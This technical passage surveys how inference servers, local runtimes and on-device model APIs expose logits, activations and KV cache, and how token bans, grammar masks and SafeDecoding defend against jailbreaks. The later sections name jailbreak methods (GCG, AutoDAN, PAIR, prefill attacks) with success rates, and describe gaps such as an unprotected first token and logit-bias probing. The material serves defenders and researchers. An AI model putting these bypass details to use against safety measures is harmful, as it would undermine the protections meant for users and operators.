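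**Activations.** Since v0.18.0, vLLM has had a feature for extracting activations. Schmitt-Ulms's *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* explains that developers previously had to patch the engine or use a slower library. Schmitt-Ulms built the feature for people who train draft models, which are small models that propose several tokens at a time for the main model to check (speculative decoding). vLLM could already pass activations to a draft model, so the feature adds a dummy draft model that stores them in its own cache, and a connector writes them to disk.

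The files are large. Four layers of Qwen3-8B, with 4,096 numbers per layer at two bytes each, come to 32 KB per token, or 268 MB for a sequence of 8,192 tokens. The server therefore returns the path to a file instead of the numbers.

vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* adds an option to save activations for generated tokens as well as the prompt. The operator has to turn off chunked prefill, which normally splits long prompts into pieces so that other users' answers can continue in between. The dummy model also occupies the setting that an operator would use for a real draft model, so the server gives up that speed-up. And because the caller learns the file's location from the finished response, the feature suits later analysis better than a probe that has to stop an answer midway. It offers no way to change the activations. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, from a competing project, calls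 the feature a strong baseline but argues that researchers need access to more kinds of internal data.

vLLM can copy KV cache blocks to CPU memory if the operator sets two start-up options, and it can also send them to another server. *Disaggregated Serving for Hybrid SSM Models in vLLM* (Lucchesi and Hu, 2026) describes a set-up in which one server processes the prompt and a second fetches the resulting cache directly from the first server's memory and writes the answer. Models that mix attention with recurrent layers required an extension to this set-up, because the two kinds of layer store different state in different layouts. NVIDIA's *LLM Examples* includes offloading and a cache connector for TensorRT-LLM.

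These features store and move the cache, but reading one request's keys and values is harder. According to an automated answer in another forum thread, *How to get kv cache value from vllm*, vLLM has no stable public interface for this. An operator can write a connector to read the data, but the code depends on vLLM's internal layout and may break with the next release.

Restoring a cache does not restore the activations either. If an engine reuses the cache for the first 5,000 tokens of a prompt, it does not recompute their activations, so a probe can't read them. LMCache's *Hidden states* describes a separate store for activations, which solves this problem but uses more memory.

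### One logits processor, from server start to blocked token

vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors* gives an example that bans every token except one. It is useless as a safeguard, but it shows how the mechanism works.

The operator writes the processor as a Python class and names it in the `--logits_processors` option when starting the server, which here runs OPT-125M, a small model from Meta with a vocabulary of 50,272 entries. vLLM imports the class, checks that it fits the required interface and creates one instance for the whole server. The processor sets up a table with an entry for each request the server can handle at once. An entry of −1 means the processor is off for that request.

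A caller then sends the prompt "The capital of France is" with the extra argument `"vllm_xargs": {"target_token": 67}`. In OPT's vocabulary, token 67 is " also". vLLM assigns the request a slot, say number 5, and the processor writes 67 into entry 5 of its table. Before the next pass through the model, vLLM copies the table to the GPU.

The model produces a row of 50,272 logits for each request in the batch. The processor looks up which slot each row belongs to. When it reaches the row for slot 5, it saves the logit of token 67, sets the entire row to minus infinity and puts the saved value back. After the softmax, " also" has a probability of 1 and " Paris" a probability of 0, so the engine has to write " also". The process repeats at the next token.

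The examples for v0.33.0 demonstrate the same mask with the older interface. vLLM runs four prompts together and applies the mask to two of them. The France prompt continues "also also also", while "The future of AI is" continues normally with "in the hands of the people". A practical safeguard would do the reverse and set only the banned tokens to minus infinity.

The operator sets the code and the list of processors on the server and must restart it to change either. The logprobs mode is also a server setting. Each request sets the target token and ordinary settings such as temperature. vLLM used to let a program supply a different processing function with each request but removed this option when it rebuilt its engine.

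SGLang accepts a logits processor inside the request itself if the operator started the server with the flag described in SGLang's *Sampling Parameters*. TensorRT-LLM takes a processor object in each request's sampling settings, as NVIDIA's *Control generated text using logits processor* demonstrates for v0.21.0rc0. In that example, the same Python program submits the request and hosts the engine, so the feature is for the operator's own code.

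### How batching complicates control

Servers combine requests because generating one token requires the GPU to read nearly all the model's weights from memory. The weights of Llama 3.1 8B take up about 16 GB at two bytes per parameter. An NVIDIA H100 reads about 3.35 TB per second, so one pass takes at least 4.8 milliseconds, consistent with vLLM's figure of about 5 milliseconds for a model of this size. The server therefore produces about 200 tokens per second with one request per pass, and could approach 12,800 with 64 requests sharing each pass, ignoring the time to read their caches. Running one user's request in its own batch so that custom code can handle it separately therefore wastes most of the hardware's capacity.

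In continuous batching, requests join and leave between forward passes, so a request's row in the batch can change. Code that steers activations or edits logits has to find the right user's row on every pass, or it may apply one user's token ban to another user's answer. vLLM's older interface required developers to track every addition, removal and move, according to an earlier version of its guide.

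The newer interface gives each request a fixed slot, but vLLM reuses the slots and does not notify the processor when a request has finished. In the example above, the processor must write −1 when a new request without a target token takes over slot 5. Otherwise the next user would get an answer consisting of "also". The v0.29.0 notes list a fix for a similar bug in vLLM itself, which failed to preserve random seeds when a batch mixed requests with and without seeds.

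Batching also means that slow code slows every user in the batch. Suppose a safeguard adds one millisecond of work to a five-millisecond pass. If the engine has to wait for it, every user gets about 17% fewer tokens per second. vLLM's older interface has a wrapper that runs single-request processors one after another. At a tenth of a millisecond each, 64 requests would add 6.4 milliseconds, more than the model's own pass takes, and throughput would fall by more than half. Code that handles the whole batch in a few GPU operations avoids most of this delay.

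A server may have to run a processor even for a request that does not need it. For example, a filter that removes only unlikely tokens does not affect greedy sampling. But vLLM applies processors to whole batches, and with the older interface it could skip such a filter only when every request in the batch used greedy sampling.

vLLM also prepares the next pass on the CPU while the GPU is still working on the current one. A safeguard that has to inspect each token in ordinary Python before the next pass starts would interrupt this overlap. The gains from Model Runner V2 give a rough idea of what is at stake, although they measure the engine's own overhead. Moving the preparation of inputs to the GPU raised throughput from about 16,000 to 25,000 tokens per second, or 56%, on a very small model that the developers chose to make the overhead visible. On a much larger model using speculative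 decoding, removing the points where CPU and GPU wait for each other cut the time per token by 6.3%. A safeguard that brings such waits back would probably matter far more on a small model than on a large one.

### How paged memory complicates control

With paged memory, the engine stores a request's KV cache in small blocks wherever there is free space and keeps a table of their locations. At 16 tokens per block, a sequence of 8,192 tokens takes up 512 blocks. To change the keys of the token at position 5,000 (counting from zero), an operator has to look up the physical location of block 312 in the request's table and edit the block's ninth entry. The operator has to repeat this in every layer the change affects, and the later tokens' entries will still reflect the old text.

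Two requests that begin with the same words may share a cache block, so the operator has to copy the block before editing it, or the other user's answer will change too. Paging mainly complicates editing the cache and copying it for a generation checkpoint. It has little effect on logits processors, which don't access the cache. Going back to one continuous stretch of memory per request would make both editing and copying easier, but Kwon and colleagues reported that vLLM's paged design handled two to four times as many requests as earlier systems at the same latency.

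### How speculative decoding complicates control

Schmitt-Ulms puts the speed-up from speculative decoding at up to two to five times, depending on the method. For each proposed token x, the engine compares the draft model's probability q(x) with the main model's probability p(x) and accepts the token with probability

min(1, p(x) / q(x))

If it rejects the token, it discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement from the positive part of p − q, rescaled to sum to 1. The result has the same distribution as ordinary sampling from p.

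A ban changes p, so the engine has to apply it before this comparison. In the Feynman example, suppose both models give "Queens" 67% and the operator bans it in the main model only. Whenever the draft model proposes "Queens", the engine rejects it and picks "New" or "Far" in a ratio of 73 to 27. The banned word never appears, but 67% of the time the engine has to throw away the rest of the draft.

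Leviathan, Kalman and Matias derived the effect on speed in 2023, in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*. If the engine accepts each proposed token with probability α, independently of the others, and the draft has k tokens, the expected number of tokens per pass is

(1 − α^(k+1)) / (1 − α)

With four draft tokens and an acceptance rate of 80%, speculative decoding generates an average of 3.36 tokens per pass of the target model. If a logits processor shifts the target model's probabilities far enough from the draft model's to lower the acceptance rate to 60%, the average falls by 31%, to 2.31 tokens.

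Speculative decoding also complicates processors that depend on earlier text. vLLM gives them one row of logits per draft token, and each row is valid only if the engine accepts all the draft tokens before it. A repetition penalty for the third draft token therefore has to count the first two, which may never appear in the answer, and remove them from the count if the engine rejects them. One of the example processors for v0.33.0, which penalises repeated phrases, avoids the problem by not starting on a server with speculative decoding, so an operator who needs it has to give up the speed-up.

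### How compiled graphs and split servers complicate control

A GPU normally receives its operations from the CPU one at a time. To avoid this overhead, inference engines record all the operations of a forward pass as a CUDA graph and replay the recording. Python code that an operator inserts into one of the model's layers runs during the recording but not during the replay. Adding a fixed steering vector still works because the addition is a GPU operation and becomes part of the recording, but a probe that relies on Python code to decide whether to stop the answer no longer works.

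The operator can rewrite such a probe as GPU operations or turn the graphs off. Turning them off slows small models the most, because the GPU finishes each operation so quickly that it has to wait for the next instruction. Some built-in features also run without the graphs. In a TensorRT-LLM example of beam search, which follows several candidate answers at once, NVIDIA turns off both CUDA graphs and the overlap between CPU and GPU. Logits processors are easier to combine with compiled graphs because they run after the model finishes its pass.

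Splitting prefill and decoding between servers can leave the first token of an answer outside a safeguard. NVIDIA's Dynamo, which coordinates groups of inference servers, activates custom logits processors only on servers that decode or do both jobs, according to the vLLM version of NVIDIA's *Logits Processing*. With SGLang, the prefill server also chooses the first token, and a test processor does not run there, according to the SGLang version of the same document. A ban set up in the same way would start with the second token. This matters because the first token can determine whether the model refuses or complies.

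### What the server's own callers can reach

The access described so far is the operator's, and callers may see only an ordinary chat interface. An operator who has modified a model privately may also want to limit logprobs, because they leak a self-hosted model's output layer just as they do a commercial model's.

Operators also need to ensure that callers cannot switch a safeguard off. In vLLM's example, a caller who leaves out `target_token` avoids the processor. A mandatory ban should therefore run on every request and take its token list from the server. A processor that relies on callers' arguments can also stay off by accident. According to the v0.29.0 notes, vLLM began forwarding these arguments as part of its support for Anthropic- and Cohere-style requests, so such a processor could have stayed off for some callers before then.

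Other options create security risks. SGLang accepts per-request processors as serialised Python, which can run arbitrary code when loaded. The feature is therefore off by default, and an operator who enables it has to trust every caller as much as they would a system administrator. vLLM warns of a similar risk with saved activations, because callers who can choose the save path can write to arbitrary locations on the server.

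Operators can add a processor by mistake. When vLLM starts, it loads every processor that the installed Python packages declare, whether or not the operator named it. Anyone checking which controls a server applies has to look at its installed packages as well as its start-up command.

### Renting an endpoint for an open-weight model

Companies such as Together AI and Fireworks AI run open-weight models on their own servers and charge for access. On a shared endpoint, the customer is in much the same position as a customer of a closed model, because the company chooses the engine and decides which settings to offer. Even if the company uses vLLM, the customer cannot load a logits processor into it.

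With an open-weights model, unlike a closed one, the customer can still download the weights, run a finished answer through the model and calculate the logprob of every token. This takes one prefill pass, which is much faster than generating the answer again. The results are approximate if the company hosting the model uses a compressed version of the weights or adds instructions to the prompt, and they come too late to change the answer.

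A dedicated endpoint reserves GPUs for one customer. Some services also let the customer choose the engine, its start-up options or the whole software package that runs on the machine. The customer then has many of an operator's controls, but the service's own software can still limit those controls. In *Add scores output from TGI*, Jerome (2026) asked on Hugging Face's forum how to get token scores from a model on Google's Vertex AI platform. The model was running on TGI, an inference server from Hugging Face. According to the replies, TGI can return the logprobs of chosen tokens and a few alternatives, but not full logits.

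Jerome got back only text. People who replied on the forum suggested that a layer that translates Vertex's request format might be dropping the details, and recommended a Vertex setting that lets requests reach TGI directly. He was still testing that setting when he last reported back. This advice comes from a forum, not official documentation, but a sensible test before renting is to send a request for logprobs through the complete service and check whether they come back.

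### Running research code inside a remote model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a research service based at Northeastern University in the United States. It hosts large open-weight models and lets researchers read and change the models' activations over the internet. In the 2024 paper *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues describe how NDIF works with NNsight, a Python library that researchers install on their own computers.

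Suppose a researcher wants to add a vector to the activations at layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B and see how the next-token logits change. She writes a few lines of Python that refer to the layer as if the model were on her laptop. NNsight turns these lines into a graph of operations to run later and sends it to NDIF, whose server carries out the operations at the right points while the model processes the prompt. The server then sends back only the values she asked to save. One activation vector from this model has 8,192 numbers, or 16 KB at two bytes each, whereas the weights take up about 140 GB.

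NDIF lets several researchers share one loaded copy of a model, so none of them has to pay for the GPUs to run it alone. But they can use only the models that NDIF hosts, and they have to wait for shared hardware. NDIF is a tool for experiments, so a company that wants to protect a live product with a probe would still need its own server.

NDIF lets users access two things that hosted APIs don't expose, activations and full logits, without holding the weights on their own machines. Providers of closed models could build something similar, but unlike NDIF, they have a reason not to, because activations and full logits would reveal much more about a secret model than the logprobs they have already withdrawn.

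## What does a model running on your own device expose?

Many people have a language model's weights on their phone or laptop, but the apps and websites that use the model cannot reach its logits, activations or KV cache. NDIF, by contrast, lets researchers change a model's activations without having its weights. Access to a local model depends on the software that runs it. Open runtimes such as llama.cpp load a model file of the user's choice and leave most of the computation accessible, while the models that Apple and Google build into their operating systems and browsers accept only prompts and a few settings.

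### What open runtimes expose

Besides llama.cpp, a C++ library with its own small server, three open runtimes are common. Transformers is Hugging Face's Python library. MLX LM is a Python package based on MLX, Apple's library for numerical computing on Apple chips. Ollama downloads and runs a model with a single command, and relies on code from llama.cpp for many models. These projects often rename functions, so the table uses the names current around the start of 2026.

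| Control | llama.cpp | Transformers | MLX LM | Ollama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read token probabilities | All logits through the library, top alternatives through the server | All logits (`output_logits`) | Logprobs for the whole vocabulary | Logprobs for up to 20 alternatives |
| Change logits | Logit bias or a custom sampler | `LogitsProcessor` | `logits_processors` | Only standard settings such as temperature and top-k |
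| Enforce a format | Grammar or JSON schema | Custom processor or an extra library | Custom processor or an extra library | JSON schema |
| Reach activations | Control vectors to change them, a callback to read them | A hook on any layer | Python code around any layer | No |
| Save the KV cache | `/slots/0?action=save` | Copy the cache object | `save_prompt_cache` | No |
| Crop the KV cache | `llama_memory_seq_rm` | `crop` | `trim_prompt_cache` | No |

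Many of llama.cpp's controls need no programming. For example, the option `--logit-bias 15043+1` makes the token " Hello" more likely, according to a 2024 help text reproduced by Rust Digger, a site that catalogues software packages. A control vector is a file of numbers that llama.cpp adds to the activations. Debian's manual page for the server lists one option to load such a file and another to load it at a chosen strength. The server also accepts response prefill, according to llama.cpp's documentation.

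Transformers gives the most direct access to activations because each layer is an ordinary Python object. A developer can attach a hook, a function that receives the layer's output and can return a changed version. This makes the library convenient for testing a probe or a steering vector, though llama.cpp usually generates text faster on a laptop.

Ollama doesn't expose many of the features of the code beneath it. Its users can supply a JSON schema but not their own grammar, and they cannot load a control vector or save a session's cache. They can often get these controls by opening the same model file in llama.cpp. Liquid AI, which makes small models for phones and laptops, has a development kit with a similar limit. Its per-request options include temperature, top-p, min-p, top-k and a JSON schema, and the documentation directs developers to llama.cpp itself as an alternative.

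A program's access to a local model also depends on how it connects. Vauban, a toolkit for testing and modifying open-weight models, can read activations and rewind the KV cache when it loads the weights itself through MLX or PyTorch. According to Vauban's *Access Levels*, it can do neither through an OpenAI-compatible endpoint. Someone who runs a model in Ollama and connects other software to its endpoint therefore gives that software about the same access as a hosted API would, even if both programs run on one laptop.

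### Returning to a saved prompt

Suppose someone wants to ask Llama 3.1 8B several questions about a manual of 8,192 tokens, on a laptop that processes 500 prompt tokens per second. Each pass through the manual takes about 16 seconds. With llama.cpp's server, the user can process it once and return to that point later:

1. Start `llama-server` with the option `--slot-save-path`, which names a folder for saved sessions.
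2. Send the manual to `/completion` with `id_slot` and `n_predict` both set to 0. The server fills the KV cache of slot 0, its place for one conversation, without writing an answer.
3. Call `/slots/0?action=save` with a file name.
4. Send the manual again, followed by the first question, to `/completion`. The server finds that the opening tokens match its cache and processes only the question before it answers.
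5. Call `/slots/0?action=restore` with the same file name.
6. Send the manual with a second question, or with the first question and a different random seed.

The saved file is about 1 GiB. A drive that reads 3 GB per second loads it in about 0.4 seconds, so each return to the manual saves roughly 16 seconds. The file contains the tokens and the cache but not the sampler's random state, so the user has to set the seed with each request.

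The fifth step is unnecessary if nothing else has used the slot, because the server compares every new prompt with its cache and drops whatever no longer matches, including the first question and its answer. The file is useful when another conversation has used the slot or the server has restarted.

Saving after every turn writes a lot of redundant data, because the server rewrites the whole file each time. MinIO's *llama.cpp + MemKV*, which promotes a storage product that avoids this, points out that the overhead grows linearly with the length of the session. If the user saves a conversation every 1,024 tokens until it reaches 8,192, the eight saves write 4.5 GiB in total to preserve a final state of 1 GiB.

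In Transformers, the developer runs the model on the manual once, copies the resulting cache with Python's `copy.deepcopy`, and passes the copy to `generate` as `past_key_values`. Copying keeps the original cache unchanged, because `generate` adds the new tokens to the cache it receives. The copy takes up another 1 GiB of memory but doesn't use the disk. To avoid making a copy, the developer can pass the original cache and call `crop(8192)` afterwards to remove the question and answer.

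In MLX LM, `save_prompt_cache` and `load_prompt_cache` write the prompt cache to a file and read it back, while `trim_prompt_cache` removes a given number of tokens from the end. `can_trim_prompt_cache` checks whether trimming is possible, because recurrent models and some models with sliding-window attention don't allow it. Some safeguards use the same operations to roll back a harmful answer.

Memory limits how many positions a laptop can keep in its cache. At 4 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 5 GB, so a computer with 16 GB has room for a few copies of the 1 GiB cache but not for the 16 GiB that the model's full window would need. llama.cpp can store the cache at about 8 bits per number, which reduces the 1 GiB to 544 MiB. Compressing the weights shifts the logits and activations slightly, so a developer who set a probe's threshold on the full-precision model should retest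 it on the compressed one.

Custom code slows generation proportionally less on a laptop than on a server. If the laptop's memory supplies 100 GB per second, reading 5 GB of weights for each token takes 50 milliseconds, so the model writes at most about 20 tokens per second. A safeguard that adds one millisecond per token then slows generation by about 2%, compared with 17% in the earlier server example, and it delays only one user. A separate classifier model is harder to add because it needs the same memory.

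### Apple's on-device model

Apple lets apps use its on-device model through a programming interface called the Foundation Models framework. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a model of about 3 billion parameters, trained to work with 2-bit weights. In iOS 26.4, prompts and answers had to share a context window of 4,096 tokens, according to InfoQ's *Apple Improves Context Window Management for its Foundation Models* (2026), so the manual in the llama.cpp example would not fit. Apple rebuilt the model for the 2026 versions of its operating systems, all numbered 27.

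In Apple's Foundation Models framework, developers can set the temperature, the sampling method, a maximum length and whether the model may call tools, according to Apple's *GenerationOptions*. Create with Swift's *Exploring the Foundation Models framework* lists the sampling methods as greedy, top-k and top-p, and the last two accept a random seed. Developers can also define a data type in Swift, Apple's programming language, and have the model fill it in, which Apple calls guided generation. Apple's *SystemLanguageModel* adds functions that report the context size and count tokens. The interface has no functions that return logits or activations, or that save or restore the KV cache.

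App developers affect the cache only through the transcript, the framework's record of a conversation. Removing entries or changing the instructions usually invalidates the cache, as Hornberger and O'Neill explain in *Build agentic app experiences with the Foundation Models framework* (2026). In 2025 Apple deliberately limited developers to adding to the transcript. They can now edit it whenever the model is not responding, so they can return a conversation to an earlier turn. By default, the framework returns the transcript to its previous state if the user cancels an answer or a tool fails with an error. This rewinds the text, and Apple advises developers to measure the effect on the cache.

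Apple has also withdrawn a way to change the model itself. Under the previous operating systems, developers could train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that gives the model a new skill. Each adapter worked with only one version of Apple's model. According to a reply in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, Apple no longer supports adapters as of OS 27. A reply in another thread, *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, recommends Core AI, a framework that runs models developers supply themselves. llama.cpp's server can still load adapters for any open-weight model it runs.

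Apple's guardrails screen both the prompt and the answer for harmful content. Developers can choose a permissive setting for transforming existing text. According to a reply in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, this setting turns the guardrails off for tasks such as summarising news articles, although the model may still refuse.

The permissive setting does not cover guided generation, and *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data* describes how this affected an app for following professional snooker. The default guardrails blocked the request "Tell me about Judd Trump", who is a well-known player. With the permissive setting, the model called the app's search tool and wrote a factual answer. But the app needed guided generation so that the model could choose between player cards, match cards and text, and the guardrails blocked the request again when guided generation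 was switched on. The developer asked whether the model should return only the player's ID number and let the app fill in the name, but the name would still be in the user's question.

Developers who use Apple's FoundationModels framework cannot keep an old version of its guardrails. In *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, a developer reported that requests that had worked a couple of weeks earlier were failing around the release of iOS 26.5. Apple lists new models for 26.4 and 27.0 but not for 26.5, so if the report is right, the filter may have changed separately from the model. Someone who runs an open model in llama.cpp decides when to update it and can remove any filter.

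### Gemini Nano in Chrome

Google's Chrome browser downloads a model called Gemini Nano the first time a website or extension needs it. The computer must have at least 22 GB of free storage and either more than 4 GB of graphics memory or 16 GB of ordinary memory with four processor cores, according to Google's *The Prompt API* (2025). Phones are not yet supported.

Extensions can set the temperature up to 2 and top-k up to 128. A Chinese edition of Google's *Prompt API* guide explains that ordinary websites can't set either by default because the same number can have different effects on different models. Google is testing a replacement that uses descriptive levels instead of numbers.

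Websites do have two controls over the answer's text that matter more for many purposes. They can require it to fit a JSON schema or a regular expression, and they can prefill its beginning. In Google's example, the developer asks for a character sheet in TOML, a configuration format, and supplies the opening line of the code block. The newest Claude models don't accept such a prefill, even from paying customers.

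A developer can also repeat most of the llama.cpp exercise in Chrome, within its smaller context window. The developer creates a session, adds the manual with `append()` and asks each question in a separate copy made with `clone()`, so neither answer affects the other. The guide recommends cloning to preserve resources but does not specify how much of the KV cache the copies share. To resume after a browser restart, the website has to supply the earlier conversation as text.

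A website can combine these functions to go back to roughly the same state the model was in partway through an answer. It stops the streaming answer, cuts the text at the chosen point and sends the text before that point to a clone as a prefill. This is less exact than cropping the cache in Transformers, because the model may divide the shortened text into different tokens and the website cannot restore the random state.

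The API gives websites no logits, activations or cache files. Google requires developers to acknowledge its policy on prohibited uses, and its guide lists no safety filter they can adjust. When a conversation outgrows the context window, Chrome removes the oldest exchanges but never the developer's system prompt.

### The same session with a remote model

Apple's framework is no longer limited to Apple's models. In OS 27, a session can use a model that runs on the device through MLX or Core AI, a larger Apple model on Apple's servers, or another company's model. Each model comes with an executor, a component that converts the transcript into the model's own format and returns the answer. Apple's *Bring an LLM provider to the Foundation Models framework* (2026) explains that the executor can hold a KV cache between requests. The executor receives the full transcript each time, compares it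 with the previous one and keeps the cached state up to the first difference. A developer can therefore manage an open model's cache by writing an executor for it, but not by using the session alone.

Anthropic released a package for Apple's Foundation Models framework on June 8, 2026, and announced it in *Building intelligent apps for Apple platforms with Claude in the Foundation Models* (2026). To switch from Apple's on-device model to Claude, a developer changes the `model:` argument when creating the session. The calls that request an answer, stream it or fill in a Swift type stay the same. But the prompts then go over the internet to Anthropic, and Apple does not see them.

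The shared interface also removes some of Claude's controls. Anthropic's *Apple Foundation Models* lists stop sequences, token counting and batch processing among the features unavailable through Apple's interface. The package caches prompts automatically, but developers cannot set the cache's lifetime or mark where a reusable section ends. Those who need these settings have to call Anthropic's API directly.

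One conversation can use both local and remote models. Anthropic suggests that when an app exceeds Claude's rate limit, it can use Apple's on-device model for that turn. Hornberger and O'Neill recommend removing private information from the transcript before an app switches to a less private model. Apple tells developers that users deserve to know which kind of model they are using, but the session interface does not itself show them. Disconnecting the device from the internet does not reliably reveal which model an app normally uses, because an app that sends prompts to Claude when online may switch to the local model when offline.

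## Which safeguards need access to token probabilities?

Someone running llama.cpp on a laptop or operating a vLLM server can change a model's logits before the engine draws each token. Most customers of hosted APIs cannot, nor can developers who use the models built into phones and browsers. Several safeguards depend on this access. The simplest safeguards ban or penalise particular tokens. Grammar masks rule out every token that would break a required format. Contrastive methods combine two sets of probabilities, for example from the original model and a more cautious copy. Watermarking chooses tokens in a pattern that someone with a secret key can detect later.

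People with less access can sometimes build a weaker version of a safeguard. In the table, "full logits" means someone can read and change every logit at every step. "Top-k logprobs" are the log probabilities of only the k most likely tokens, and a "logit bias" is a list of fixed adjustments that a caller sends with a request.

| Method | Full logits | Top-k logprobs | Logit bias alone | Text alone |
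|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or penalise tokens | Any rule, including rules that depend on earlier tokens | See how likely an unwanted token was | Fixed bans and penalties | Search the answer and ask again |
| Enforce a grammar | Exact enforcement | Pick the likeliest of a few labels | Restrict an answer to one-token labels | Check the format and ask again |
| Combine two distributions | Exact | Approximate, with one request per token and response prefill | No | Choose among several answers |
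| Watermark | Exact | Approximate, with one request per token and response prefill | Favour one fixed list of tokens | Choose among several versions of each sentence |

### Banning and penalising tokens

A logit bias adds a number b_i to the logit of token i before the softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i + b_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j + b_j)

Suppose a user makes a harmful request and the answer can start with "Sure", "I" or "Sorry", whose logits are 3, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 30.2, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the operator subtracts 2 from the logit of "Sure", its exponential falls to 2.7 and the total to 12.8. The probabilities become 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21, so a greedy engine now starts with "I" instead of "Sure".

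A bias of −2 divides any token's odds by about 7.4. This is enough to change the outcome for a token at 67%, which falls to about 22%, but a token at 99.9% only falls to 99.3%. Changing the opening token also does little to determine whether the model refuses, because "I" can lead to "I can't help with that" or "I can help with that".

A complete ban on a word fails when other tokens have the same meaning. If the example also includes "Certainly" with a logit of 2.5, the probabilities become 47% for "Sure", 29% for "Certainly", 17% for "I" and 6% for "Sorry". If the operator then bans "Sure", the softmax redistributes its probability among the rest, and "Certainly" rises to 55%. The chance that the answer opens by agreeing falls only from 76% to 55%. The operator can ban "Certainly" too, but the model can still write "Of course", switch to another language or spell "Sure" from smaller tokens.

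Banning the first token of a long word often blocks many harmless words that begin with the same token. A logits processor can instead ban the last token only after the word's earlier tokens have appeared. A fixed logit bias applies at every position, so using it to ban the last token would also block other words that contain that token.

Bans work better when the exact token matters. For example, many models open a tool call with a special token, and an operator can ban that token to stop a chatbot from using tools. This is reliable unless the surrounding software also accepts the marker spelled out in ordinary characters.

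A caller who can set a bias can also use it to measure hidden probabilities. In the first example, the caller could lower the bias on "Sure" in small steps under greedy sampling until the answer starts with "I" instead. The switch happens when the bias goes just below −1, so the two logits are 1 apart. Carlini et al. used the same method to extract weights from models whose APIs did not return logprobs.

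### Masking by a grammar

To enforce a grammar, the engine keeps track of the set A of tokens that could legally come next. It sets every other logit to minus infinity, so the remaining probabilities become

p'_i = p_i / Σ_{j∈A} p_j for i in A, and 0 otherwise

This guarantees the form of the output. For example, an assistant that drafts emails might have a schema that lists three permitted recipients. When the model reaches the address field, the engine allows only tokens that continue one of the three addresses, so a malicious instruction hidden in an incoming email can't make the model address its reply to anyone else. But the body of the email is free text, and the schema doesn't limit what the model writes there.

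Masks can also hide uncertainty. If a model assigns a 90% probability to "It depends", 6% to "Yes" and 4% to "No", a grammar that allows only "Yes" and "No" makes it output "Yes" 60% of the time. Software that receives only the answer cannot detect that the model assigned 90% to "It depends".

*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) considers a mask that forces a refusal. A separate classifier first labels the request, and if the label is "harmful", the engine constrains the opening tokens so that the model can only write a fixed refusal. The paper proves that this system produces the same outputs as one in which the classifier blocks requests directly. The constraint therefore guarantees the refusal but doesn't correct the classifier's mistakes. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) warns that grammars can also work against safety training.

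Callers with access only to text lose less when enforcing a format than with the other methods. A program can check a format exactly, so the caller can discard a badly formed answer and ask again. If 95% of answers fit the schema, this takes an average of 1.05 attempts.

### SafeDecoding

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found in *SafeDecoding* that during jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training), refusal words remained among a model's most likely first tokens even when "Sure" dominated. Their method raises the probabilities of those tokens by comparing the model with a more cautious copy, which they call the expert.

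To make the expert, they collected 36 harmful requests in 18 categories and had the original model answer them. They used GPT-4 to keep only the answers that refused, then fine-tuned the model on these with a small adapter. At each protected step, the engine runs both models and ranks their tokens by probability. It takes the top k tokens from each list, with the smallest k at which the lists share at least c tokens, and considers only the shared ones. It then scores each token x as

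P(x) = p(x) + α [p′(x) − p(x)]

where p is the original model's probability and p′ the expert's, and rescales the scores to add up to 1. An α of 0 gives the original model and an α of 1 gives the expert. Xu and colleagues used α = 3, which exaggerates the difference between the two, and c = 5.

For example, the earlier probabilities for "Sure", "I" and "Sorry" were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the expert gives them 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, the formula yields scores of −1.04, 0.42 and 1.62. If the engine treats the negative score as zero, "I" gets 21% and "Sorry" 79%. On a harmless request, both models would favour a helpful opening, so the formula would change little.

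The engine uses this formula for only the first two tokens, then returns to ordinary decoding. Xu and colleagues protected the start because, as with prefill attacks, a model that begins by agreeing often goes on to comply. They also expected that using the expert throughout would make answers overcautious and slow. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded without and with SafeDecoding on two 7-billion-parameter chat models.

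| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters | 100% → 4% | 32% → 0% |
| AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm | 88% → 0% | 2% → 0% |
| PAIR, in which another model rewrites the prompt | 88% → 4% | 18% → 4% |
| DeepInception, which uses nested fictional scenes | 100% → 0% | 10% → 0% |
| SAP30, a set of edited attack prompts | 83% → 9% | 0% → 0% |
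| Ready-made jailbreak templates | 40% → 5% | 0% → 0% |

With SafeDecoding, the models stayed nearly as helpful on MT-Bench, a test of general instruction-following scored out of 10. Vicuna fell from 6.70 to 6.63 and Llama 2 from 6.38 to 6.07. The average time per token rose by 7% for Vicuna and 3% for Llama 2. The delay would be greater for long prompts, because the expert's weights produce different keys and values, so it needs its own prefill. On the laptop that took 16 seconds to process a manual of 8,192 tokens, SafeDecoding would add about 16 seconds before the first word.

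The attack figures probably overstate how well SafeDecoding works. Xu and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the answer contained a stock refusal phrase, and SafeDecoding makes such phrases more likely. They report that in 31 of 250 responses the model first refused and then complied. However, GPT-4's ratings of harm, on a scale from 1 to 5, also fell sharply, from 4.7 to 1.12 for GCG on Vicuna, so the method did more than change the wording of answers.

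A hosted customer who has top-k logprobs and response prefill could imitate SafeDecoding. The customer would request one token, combine the returned probabilities with the expert model's, choose a token and send it back as a prefill. Since the method covers two tokens, this takes only two extra requests. Finding an expert model is harder, because a customer of a closed model has no weights to fine-tune and a substitute would need the same vocabulary.

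### What later tests found

Wang, Zhu and Cheng attacked models by prefilling the first words of a harmful answer (*Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, 2025). With ten prefilled tokens, the attack succeeded on Llama 2 7B 33.0% of the time without a defence and 33.9% with SafeDecoding. This is expected, because SafeDecoding was designed to protect the opening of the answer, which the attacker has already written.

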